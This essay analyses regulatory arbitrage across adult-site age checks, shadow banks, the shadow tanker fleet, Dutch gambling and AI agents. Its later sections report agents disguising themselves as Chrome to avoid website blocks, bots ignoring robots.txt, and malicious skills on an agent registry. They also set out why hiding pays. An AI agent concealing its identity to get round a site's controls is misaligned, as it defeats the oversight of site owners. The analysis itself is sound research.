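### Why these rules attracted good participants

None of these studies counted exploiters before and after a rule took effect, so they can't show directly that exploiters became a smaller share of participants. But the participation model can explain why the rules helped.

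In the model's original example, the check burdened honest agents more than exploiters and raised the exploiter share from 20% to 26.7%. eBay's 2008 change was closer to a rule that places no burden on honest agents. If such a rule imposed a burden of 40 on exploiters, all 80 honest agents and 16 of the 20 exploiters would stay, and the exploiter share would fall to 16.7%. Better information about past conduct can lower the exploiter share in this way because it is likely to hurt bad sellers more than honest ones.

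A rule that burdens honest agents can still work if buyers pay them more for complying. Suppose only honest agents pass the original check, and buyers pay those who pass an extra 30 a year. Their net burden falls from 40 to 10, so 72 of them stay. With 17.5 exploiters remaining, the exploiter share is 19.6%, slightly lower than before the check. But if exploiters fool the check and collect the extra 30 too, all 20 of them stay and their share is 21.7%. The payment has to depend on something exploiters can't easily fake, such as a long record of satisfied buyers, rather than on a seal like TRUSTe's, which was too easy for them to get.

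The effect of stricter rules also depends on what happens to those who don't meet the standard. A seller who lost eBay's badge could still sell there and try to earn it back, and a participant who disliked punishment could choose the other group. But a small company that couldn't afford to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley had no less strict tier to move to within Nasdaq, so it had more reason to list in London.

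## What happens when business can move beyond the rule's reach?

The small companies that chose London over Nasdaq are an example of regulatory arbitrage by suppliers. Customers can move too, so an honest firm can stay in the market, follow every rule and still lose its customers.

Suppose 80 honest sellers and 20 exploiters have 100 customers each, and a new rule requires buyers to upload identification. The honest sellers ask for it, the exploiters don't, and the honest sellers lose a quarter of their customers, or 2,000 people. Exploiters still make up 20% of sellers because no seller has left. But if all 2,000 customers go to exploiters, the exploiters' share of customers rises from 20% to 40%. If the 2,000 stop buying altogether, that share rises only to 25%, and exploiters have no more victims than before.

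Total harm depends on where the lost trade goes and how much worse things are there. If each kind of firm remains as harmful as it was before the rule, total harm rises when

*fraction of lost trade that moves to noncompliant firms × (harm per sale there ÷ harm per sale at compliant firms) > 1*

If half of the lost trade moves to noncompliant firms, an average sale there has to do more than twice as much harm as an average lost sale for total harm to rise. If all of it moves, slightly more harm is enough. A noncompliant firm here is any firm that ignores the rule, whether or not it is an exploiter.

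### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of where customers go come from pornography websites. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring these sites to check that visitors were at least 18, and 24 other US states passed similar laws. A site typically has to ask for government identification, credit card details or a face scan, and fines can reach thousands of dollars a day.

Pornhub, the largest adult site, blocked everyone in most of these states, including adults. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suggest that Pornhub was too well known to ignore the laws, especially after a scandal over child sexual abuse material on the site. The rivals attracted less attention, and it was unclear whether a state could sue their owner, which is based in the Czech Republic. Pornhub's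 owner is also foreign, but the Texas attorney general sued it in February 2024, and Pornhub blocked the state 17 days later.

Brown and colleagues used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose users had agreed to let the research company Comscore track them between 2022 and 2024. Software on each device recorded which sites it visited and for how long. Many people get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else. A website's own traffic figures would place such a visitor in the wrong state, but Comscore knew where each user lived.

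Because the laws took effect at different times, Brown and colleagues could use a method called stacked difference-in-differences. For each of 15 states, they looked at the period from 16 weeks before Pornhub's block to roughly two months after it, and compared devices in that state with devices in states where Pornhub remained available throughout. If weekly viewing fell by 0.9 minutes in the first group and 0.1 minutes in the second, they would attribute the difference of 0.8 minutes to the block. They then combined ("stacked") the 15 comparisons into one estimate. Pornhub viewing had followed similar trends in both groups before the blocks, which makes the comparison more credible.

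In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was down by 54%. Time on XVideos rose by about a third and time on XNXX by about a fifth. For the 25 most used adult sites, which Brown and colleagues sorted by whether they had restricted access at all, the result was roughly this:

| | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that restricted access | 50 | 30, through VPNs |
| Sites that ignored the law | 50 | 60 |
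| Total | 100 | 90 |

Compliant sites lost 40% of their viewing time. Half of the lost viewing moved to sites that ignored the law, and the other half stopped altogether. Noncompliant sites' share of viewing rose from 50% to 67%, while total viewing fell by a tenth. Across all adult sites, including more than 200,000 smaller ones, viewing fell 8%, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 11%.

Viewing fell by half on Pornhub but rose on its rivals, so looking at either alone would have given a misleading picture of the laws' effect. Brown and colleagues also found no meaningful shift to fringe sites outside the top 25. Almost all the viewing that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already large and familiar. These adults' behaviour doesn't fit the common fear that such laws push people to the worst sites on the internet.

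Comscore doesn't record directly whether someone is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues inferred the 30 VPN hours from the time that people in blocked states still spent on compliant sites. Some of that time might have gone to looking at Pornhub's notice about the block, but such visits should have become rarer as people learned about it, and Brown and colleagues saw no sign of a decline. Compliant sites kept the visitors who used VPNs, but nobody checked those visitors' ages. Very little of the remaining 90 hours was spent behind an age check either.

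Search data suggest the same thing. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, a preprint by Lang and colleagues, compared Google searches in states that had passed such laws with a weighted mix of other states. Three months after the laws, searches were down by 51% for the main compliant site, up by 48.1% for the main noncompliant one, and up by 23.6% for VPNs. These percentages don't measure how many hours of viewing moved to other sites or stopped. Google also locates people by their internet address, which a VPN changes.

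Brown and colleagues didn't measure whether the sites that gained trade were more harmful. A site that refuses to check ages isn't necessarily exploitative in other ways, and Pornhub, the compliant market leader, had a troubled history of its own. Before the laws, Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders, and users moved to its less careful competitors, according to work by Madio and colleagues that Brown and colleagues cite. But half of the trade lost under the laws ended instead of moving to other sites. If harm is proportional to viewing time, total harm rose only if an average hour on a noncompliant site was more than twice as harmful as an hour on a compliant one.

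Legislators wanted to protect children, but the panel contains only adults. Indirect evidence about children is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would too. Yet viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without. The panel also doesn't capture private browsing windows, and 87% of its devices are computers, although most Pornhub visits come from phones. Two months is also a short time, and the drop in total viewing was larger in the second month than in the first, so the final effect could differ from both.

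### Mortgages from lenders that aren't banks

In the American mortgage market, business moved over several years to shadow banks, which are legal lenders that don't take deposits and so escape much of the regulation that applies to banks. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018). Growth was especially fast among "fintech" lenders, which handle applications online.

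Heavier regulation after the financial crisis could explain this, but so could better technology. To separate the two, Buchak and colleagues used four increases in the burden on banks:

- higher capital requirements, which make banks fund more of their lending with their owners' money
- tougher treatment of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee)
- lawsuits over earlier mortgages
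- the closure of one federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose banks passed to another

These changes affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Buchak and colleagues found that banks retreated most where their regulatory burden had grown most, and that shadow banks "partially filled these gaps". There would be no particular reason to expect this pattern if technology alone had drawn borrowers away.

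The geographical comparison shows that regulation mattered, but not how much of the national change it caused. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market, and they attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. An earlier version put the figures at up to 55% and 35%, as Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reports. The split therefore depends somewhat on the model, though regulation has the larger share in both versions.

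It is much harder to call the new suppliers worse in this case. Fintech lenders appeared to offer a better product and charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more for it, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers who paid the extra presumably valued the convenience.

An earlier abstract by Buchak and colleagues adds that shadow banks grew more among less creditworthy borrowers. They may have lent carelessly, or they may have served people whom banks had become too cautious to serve. Telling these explanations apart would require default rates for similar borrowers at banks and shadow banks.

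There are two better reasons to worry that a comparison of products would miss. First, fintech lenders depended almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that support the mortgage market, so much of the loss on a bad loan could fall on someone other than the lender. Second, shadow banks may be less dependable in a crisis. Buchak and colleagues note in their slides that the largest ones left the market immediately after the 2008 crisis, before the sector grew again. The system could therefore have become more fragile even if customers in 2015 were better served.

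So banks shrank without disappearing, the lenders that took over some of their business were not clearly worse, and the effect on total harm is unknown. Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, argued in a lecture that regulators must analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together (Seru, 2019). A supervisor who examined only banks after 2008 would have seen them taking fewer mortgage risks and might have concluded that the risks were gone.

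### Tankers outside the price cap

Sanctions on Russian oil are a harder test because their designers wanted the trade to continue. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold above a set price, at first $60 a barrel. They hoped to cut Russia's income without causing a shortage that would raise prices everywhere.

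Many mainstream shipowners and insurers withdrew from the trade. Much of the oil moved to what is now called the shadow fleet, a loose collection of tankers that often have hidden owners, frequently change flags and carry insurance that may not pay out after a spill. Many are old, and owners could now find buyers for tankers they might otherwise have sold for scrap. The price cap did not create all of this fleet, since some of the ships had already been carrying Iranian or Venezuelan oil.

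The ships that took over the trade look riskier than those that left, judging by their age and insurance. But these are signs of danger, not evidence of actual damage. Doubtful insurance mostly affects who pays for a spill. It makes a spill more likely only if owners who can't be made to pay take less care, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof defendants predicts.

Accidents would be more direct evidence, but their number could rise just because the fleet had grown. A better measure is accidents per voyage, compared with ordinary tankers of the same age. If the rate is higher for shadow tankers, hidden ownership and weak insurance are probably adding to the danger; otherwise, the problem is that old ships stayed at sea.

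Because the oil kept flowing, nearly all the trade that mainstream ships gave up went to other ships. The fraction that moves in the formula above is therefore close to one, so even a modest increase in risk per voyage raises the total risk of a spill. Unlike the age-check laws, this rule ended too little trade to offset the extra risk. It could still have achieved its purpose of reducing Russian revenue, but the people whose beaches a spill would pollute, such as those in Denmark, didn't necessarily choose that trade-off.

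### Measuring who gambles outside the rules

Most regulators don't know how much business has moved beyond their reach. The Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, estimates this twice a year. The Netherlands has licensed online casinos and bookmakers since October 2021, and the regulator compares their share of the market with that of unlicensed sites. It publishes one figure for players and another for spending, defined as the amount players lose (stakes minus prizes).

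Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) estimated that licensed operators had only 53% of spending in the second half of 2025, though they had 91% or 95% of players, depending on how one counts people who use both licensed and unlicensed sites.

Licensed sites took about €100 million a month from roughly 500,000 players, or €200 each. If that was 53% of all spending, unlicensed sites took about €89 million. Only around 50,000 people a month used them, so each would have lost nearly €1,800, about nine times as much. A regulator that counted only players would think the unlicensed market was small, but the amount spent there would lead it to conclude that the people most in need of protection were largely outside the system.

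Neither figure is reliable. The player estimate comes from software on the devices of about 6,000 people, of whom some 300 gamble online. If a tenth of those use unlicensed sites, the estimate for the whole country rests on about 30 people. The spending estimate relies on how often people search for unlicensed operators on Google. Kansspelautoriteit traced an apparent surge in illegal gambling in the spring of 2026 entirely to three operators with implausibly high search numbers. Suspecting manipulation, it removed the three from the data. Businesses outside a rule's reach can apparently also distort estimates of their own size.

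The latest report put the licensed share of spending at about 59% for 2025, up from 54% in 2024 (Evans, 2026, *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*). Earlier estimates for 2025 were lower, at 51% for the early part of the year in *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt* and 53% for the second half. Those figures cannot average to 59%, so the method or the definition must have changed. In a letter to parliament, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026), the government described the overall picture as unchanged.

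The uncertainty is a pity, because the Netherlands had just tightened its rules considerably. Limits on play took effect in October 2024. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) reports that the gambling tax then rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. After the first increase, three licensed operators announced that they would leave. Licensed online spending fell by 18.5% in 2025, after growing by 4.9% the year before. Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026) attributes the fall partly to the limits and the tax. A general slump can't explain it, because licensed online gambling in the EU as a whole grew by 11% in 2025.

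It is unclear whether the missing money went to unlicensed sites. Licensed operators had far fewer players with high losses after the changes, but heavy gamblers who disappeared from their records may have cut back or gone elsewhere. Players also used more licensed sites, an average of 3.2 in late 2025 compared with 2.8 a year earlier. The regulator suspects that some were getting around limits that apply to each account, which they could do without leaving the licensed market.

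The fall in licensed revenue is not by itself evidence that gamblers moved to unlicensed sites. Taken at face value, the newest figures imply that unlicensed spending fell too. If licensed spending fell by 18.5% while its share rose from 54% to 59%, unlicensed spending must have fallen by about a third, and total spending by about a quarter. The rules would then have reduced both licensed and unlicensed gambling. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's impression, from its panel, that more people were playing only at unlicensed sites. The share estimates are also unstable, having changed by six points or more between reports. With the older estimates for 2025, unlicensed spending would still have fallen, but by much less.

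Licensed revenue recovered by about 11% in the first half of 2026, to around €670 million. The regulator said the football World Cup may have helped, so the recovery isn't strong evidence either.

Even so, the Dutch approach is better than counting licences or fines, because it covers people who have left the regulated market and weights them by how much they spend. An operator of an agent marketplace could copy it by estimating how many of its former customers now install skills from elsewhere. The operator would need a larger panel and a method that is harder for outsiders to manipulate, and would have to apply any change in method to earlier years too.

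Measurement doesn't bring the unlicensed sites within the regulator's reach. *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, has said fines on illegal operators are hardly ever collected. He has also called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator can beat a black market that crosses borders, according to *KSA Chairman* (Tupikova, 2026). His agency is now working with Google on an EU list of approved operators and keeping fines on large technology companies in reserve.

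This moves the rule to a company that the regulator can find and that has plenty to lose. Pornhub's owner wants something similar for age checks, where the phone or computer would verify its user's age once and pass the result to each site. Brown and colleagues point out that this could stop people from using VPNs to avoid the checks, since the device would send the same result wherever it appeared to be. It would have no effect on sites that don't request the result.

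## Do websites punish AI agents that identify themselves?

Website owners who want to keep AI agents out have a problem like the Dutch regulator's, because the agents they can reach most easily are the ones that identify themselves. A program that requests a web page sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. A person's browser might send one containing "Chrome". OpenAI collects training data with a crawler, a bot that moves through websites and downloads their pages, and its string contains "GPTBot". Whoever runs the software chooses the text, so a site can't rely on it.

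A site owner can leave instructions for bots in a public file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that each named bot should avoid and can set a minimum wait between requests. Site owners have used these files since 1994, but a bot that ignores the instructions still gets the page. An owner can also set the server to turn away any visitor whose user-agent string names an unwelcome bot, but this works only on bots that give their real names.

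Suppose an agent compares prices on 100 shopping sites, 60 of which don't allow AI agents. If it declares itself, it reaches 40 sites. If it doesn't, and the 60 sites recognise only one undeclared agent in five, it reaches 88. In the participation model, losing those 48 sites is a burden of complying that an agent avoids by hiding. The agent is better off declaring itself only if the expected loss from getting caught is greater than the value of the 48 sites, or if sites offer declared agents something in return.

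Website owners often welcome search engines' crawlers by name because search engines send them visitors. AI applications send far fewer. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) estimated that AI applications fetched about 135 pages in real time for each visitor they sent to a site, and the extra traffic raises the site's costs. So an owner may block AI agents to protect a business, without believing that any particular agent is dishonest.

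### Which bots obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded 130 self-declared bots on 36 university websites over 40 days. They also ran an experiment of about eight weeks on one busy site, starting with its ordinary robots.txt file and making the instructions stricter every two weeks. At the university's request, the two strictest versions exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines.

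| Instruction to bots | Average compliance | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 62% | Share of waits that lasted at least 30 seconds |
| Visit only one section of the site | 31% | Share of requests for that section or robots.txt |
| Stay away completely | 26% | Share of requests for robots.txt alone |

Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter, but each instruction had its own measure, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Many bots had already been waiting 30 seconds before the file told them to. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a bot that ignores a ban can count for much more than one that obeys it and makes few requests.

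Compliance varied widely between bots. Under the total ban, OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot requested nothing except robots.txt. Headless browsers, which software operates without a visible window, complied about 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues think most of these were scrapers that did not identify themselves. On this site, the total ban therefore kept out crawlers that three large companies run openly but had almost no effect on software with unknown owners.

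Other programs also appeared to be using the names of 18 well-known bots. In most cases there were few suspicious requests, but impostors may have committed some of the recorded violations, and a site owner could block the real bot for something it didn't do.

### What TollBit's figures measure

TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers, has reported a steep rise in violations. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives TollBit's figure for late 2025, and PPC Land (2026) describes the company's report on the first half of 2026.

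| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The same | 13.3% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | The same | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | Identified page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites | About 15% |

TollBit changed what it was measuring, so the drop to 15% does not show an improvement. The 2026 figure counts agents instead of requests and covers only European sites. It also covers only page fetchers, which load a page when a chatbot needs it to answer someone's question.

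TollBit runs a paywall that charges AI bots for entry, and it works with security companies that block them. It therefore benefits when publishers worry about scraping, although that doesn't make its figures wrong.

A larger problem is that more prohibitions produce more violations even when a bot's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a bot requests the same 100 pages every day. Its violation rate is 10% if site owners forbid 10 of those pages and 30% if they forbid 30.

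Website owners have been adding prohibitions on AI bots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that the share of reputable news sites banning at least one AI bot rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. But TollBit's violation rate rose ninefold in a single year, so new prohibitions probably explain only part of the increase. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different sites, and a site that already bans one bot can ban more.

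Another part may come from a change in the kinds of bots. According to Digiday, training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and last quarters of 2025, while page fetches rose by about 33%. Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to page fetchers. OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not, because a person asked for the page, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that its page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, would comply.

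In Kim and colleagues' experiment early that year, ChatGPT-User fully obeyed the total ban but did badly when told to visit only one section. TollBit found that by the last quarter, 42% of ChatGPT-User's requests went to sites that had banned it. It still gave its real name, so these figures are evidence of open noncompliance rather than hiding.

TollBit also has trouble counting agents that hide. If a developer replaced a declared bot that broke the rules with an undeclared one, the violations would disappear from the figures, lowering the violation rate. PPC Land points out a similar problem with new agents, which can't break a rule that names them until someone writes it.

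### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-documented case of a company declining to identify its agent involves Perplexity, an AI search company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon requires such agents to identify themselves. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the companies' dispute centred on this requirement because Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string showing when the assistant was active. Amazon said it could have used the string to block the assistant.

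In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) argued that Amazon needs to know which visitors are agents so it can monitor them and protect customers' data. He cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet and steal information. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method. He alleged that Perplexity had agreed in November 2024 to stop an earlier shopping feature, then returned in 2025 with an agent that identified itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon said publicly that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

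Perplexity replied that Amazon was "blocking user choice" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It argued that an agent has the "same permissions" as the person it works for, which implies that the agent doesn't have to identify itself (*Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*). In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

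Amazon also has a commercial reason to want control over agents. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that sellers pay Amazon for prominent positions in its search results, which an agent can ignore. It adds that websites have long disabled features for some browsers, so browser makers learned to send identification strings that resemble their competitors'. Chrome's own string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". Websites that treated browsers differently by name therefore gave honest companies a reason to obscure their browsers' identities long before AI agents existed.

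Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an injunction would limit consumers'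 choices. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

The ruling concerns only the anti-hacking laws and the evidence available at an early stage of the case. Cooley notes that the result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with a website's servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the court also said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. If so, shoppers could be held liable for their agent's failure to identify itself.

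Amazon can still block any agent it recognises, so it could have shut out Perplexity's assistant without going to court if the assistant had identified itself. Because it didn't, Amazon had to sue, and has so far lost. This gives other developers a good reason not to identify their agents.

But Perplexity is more like the developer who stays in a market and stops complying with one of its rules than like an exploiter. Its users chose the assistant, and nothing in the ruling suggests that it cheated them. Declining to identify the agent does hurt Amazon, because it makes the assistant harder to distinguish from software that steals card details.

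### How many agents disclose what they are

Many other agents lack a clear policy of identifying themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) compiles public information about 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented policy of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish stable user-agent strings and network addresses | 7 |
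| Present themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic | 6 |
| Say that their crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that a request is genuine. This prevents impostors from using the agent's name, but it also lets a site reliably block the agent.

The 21 agents with no documented disclosure may still identify themselves to websites. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test what the agents sent, so a developer may have left a normal practice unmentioned. Thirteen of the 30 agents are tools for automating work inside businesses, and their makers generally leave disclosure to the customer. The evidence of hiding is firmer for the six agents that present themselves as Chrome traffic, because their documentation describes it. The index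 does not record why their developers chose this.

TollBit wants governments to require every automated agent to identify itself. On its own, such a law would mostly bind honest developers and give websites more agents to block, so some proposals also include verified identity or protection for those who disclose.

By analogy, if a company punished staff only for mistakes they admitted, it would probably hear about fewer mistakes, but staff might make just as many.

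### What obedient crawlers can still read

Blocking also changes what a rule-following crawler finds. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took a list of reputable and misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, and checked which sites with a robots.txt file banned AI bots.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
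| Ban at least one AI bot | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI bots named | 15.5 | 0.77 |

More than half of the reputable sites banned GPTBot, compared with under 5% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites made up 13% of all the sites in the table, and their share would stay at 13% for a crawler that ignored the bans. If a crawler obeyed bans by half of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites, the misinformation share of the sites it could still visit would rise to about 23%.

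Some servers also refuse bots solely because of the name they declare. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests with different user-agent strings and found that 16.9% of reputable sites refused both Anthropic names they tried, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites.

This resembles Akerlof's used-car market more than an exit driven by enforcement. Reputable publishers spend money on reporting and usually get little from crawlers in return, so they withdraw, like owners of good cars who can't get a fair price. Sites that want to spread a message have less reason to withdraw. Resources may also explain part of the difference, since reputable sites are often more popular and may have more staff to manage access.

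The effect on AI models is unclear. The 23% is a share of sites, not pages or readers, and the sample is not the whole web. Developers can also filter out unreliable sources and pay for good ones. TollBit counted almost 40 licensing agreements between OpenAI and publishers by 2025. Publishers may also reconsider blocking AI crawlers. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked them lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

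### Leaving or hiding

There is strong evidence that agents have an incentive to hide their identity, but the evidence that honest agents have left is limited to individual sites. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the total ban stopped GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot from collecting pages while most headless browsers carried on, a small example of a rule removing obedient participants and leaving others behind. But the ban was meant to exclude these crawlers, and it shut them out of one university website rather than a whole market. They also kept checking the site's robots.txt file. Under the ordinary version of that file, 78 named bots visited the site, compared with 75 under the total ban.

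AI agents as a group are not leaving the web. TollBit counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 by the end of the year. Exploiters could still be replacing honest agents within that traffic, but nobody has measured what share of the visits comes from exploiters.

It is also uncertain whether blocking has caused agents to hide. TollBit argues that publishers' controls helped push developers towards browsers that look like human visitors. It found that requests from Perplexity's declared bots fell by 19% in the second quarter of 2025, and suggested that undeclared bots might have replaced them. But Perplexity could just have needed fewer pages. Developers also have another reason to use full browsers, because an agent often needs one to fill a shopping basket or book a table.

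A recent change at Cloudflare may allow a better test. The company, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block AI agents by default on pages with advertising, but only for newly added domains. Researchers could compare sites that joined shortly before that date with sites that joined shortly after. If the newer sites had fewer declared visits and more undeclared automated visits, some agents had probably stopped identifying themselves. If they only had fewer declared visits, agents had more likely stopped visiting. The researchers would first need a way to recognise undeclared agents.

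## Does screening in markets for agent skills catch the right publishers?

A marketplace for agent skills can inspect the files that publishers submit, whereas a website often has to judge an AI agent by the name it gives. The best-studied example of such a marketplace is ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. OpenClaw may have access to its user's email, files and passwords, so a malicious skill can do serious damage.

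### The first audit and the checks that followed

OpenClaw, the project that runs the ClawHub skill registry, describes it as "open to publishing". Early in 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the registry. *ClawHavoc* (Koi, 2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign.

About 12% of the listings were therefore malicious, but exploiters were probably a much smaller share of publishers, since one operator can post hundreds of listings. Permanently banning whoever ran that campaign would have removed the source of 98% of the malicious skills Koi found. Deleting only the listings would have left the operator free to post more.

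By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. If Koi had found them all, the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen below 8%.

Findings like these led ClawHub to add automatic checks, according to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. ClawHub began sending each new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. OpenClaw said that ClawHub would automatically approve skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would also re-scan every active skill daily. OpenClaw expected some false positives at first and gave publishers an address for complaints.

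By May the process had more stages. After a publisher uploads a skill or links to its source, three scanners examine it. An AI reviewer called ClawScan then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' results and the skill's origin and moderation history.

ClawHub can also penalise a whole account. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and may automatically warn anyone who reaches its threshold for a possible ban. If the publisher still meets the threshold in a later scan, ClawHub may automatically act against the account, though the publisher can appeal.

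### Three scanners that rarely flag the same skill

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released the results for 67,453 skills on the registry at the end of May. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they were studying their own system.

VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. The static-analysis scanner searches code and text for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to help assess a skill's instructions to an agent and how much access the skill requests.

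| ClawScan's rating | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, had flags from all three scanners. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. No two scanners overlapped on more than 10.4% of the skills that either of them flagged.

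Part of the reason is that SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their overlap would have been just 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but we would expect about half by chance, because it flagged nearly half of all skills. Koc and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and no pair scored above 0.082.

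How often scanners disagree doesn't show how often they are wrong. Suppose ten skills out of 100 contain malware and another ten ask for access they don't explain. A perfect malware scanner and a perfect access checker would flag entirely different skills without either making a mistake. If two scanners flagged the same ten honest skills, they would agree completely, but every flag would be wrong. The scanners on ClawHub do look for different things. VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged most of those that ClawScan rated suspicious.

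ClawScan's ratings can't show which scanner is right, because they are automated too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them. The model also receives SkillSpector's results before producing a rating, so agreement between ClawScan and SkillSpector is weak evidence that either is correct.

The label "suspicious" also covers much more than dishonesty. Koc and colleagues describe it as a recommendation to review a skill before trusting it, for reasons such as unclear disclosure or unusually broad access. ClawHub had about 124 suspicious skills for every malicious one. If honest publishers released most of the suspicious skills, they received most of the warnings.

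In May, 0.3% of skills were rated malicious, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. Screening may explain part of the drop. But Koi and ClawScan used different criteria, thousands of new listings had lowered the malicious share, and the May data leave out skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

### How often the scanners are wrong

To measure screening errors, someone has to decide independently which skills deserve a flag. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two reviewers do this for 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, the reviewers decided that 69 raised a concern a person should look into and 111 did not. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent the 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive from March.

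| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Other skills that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

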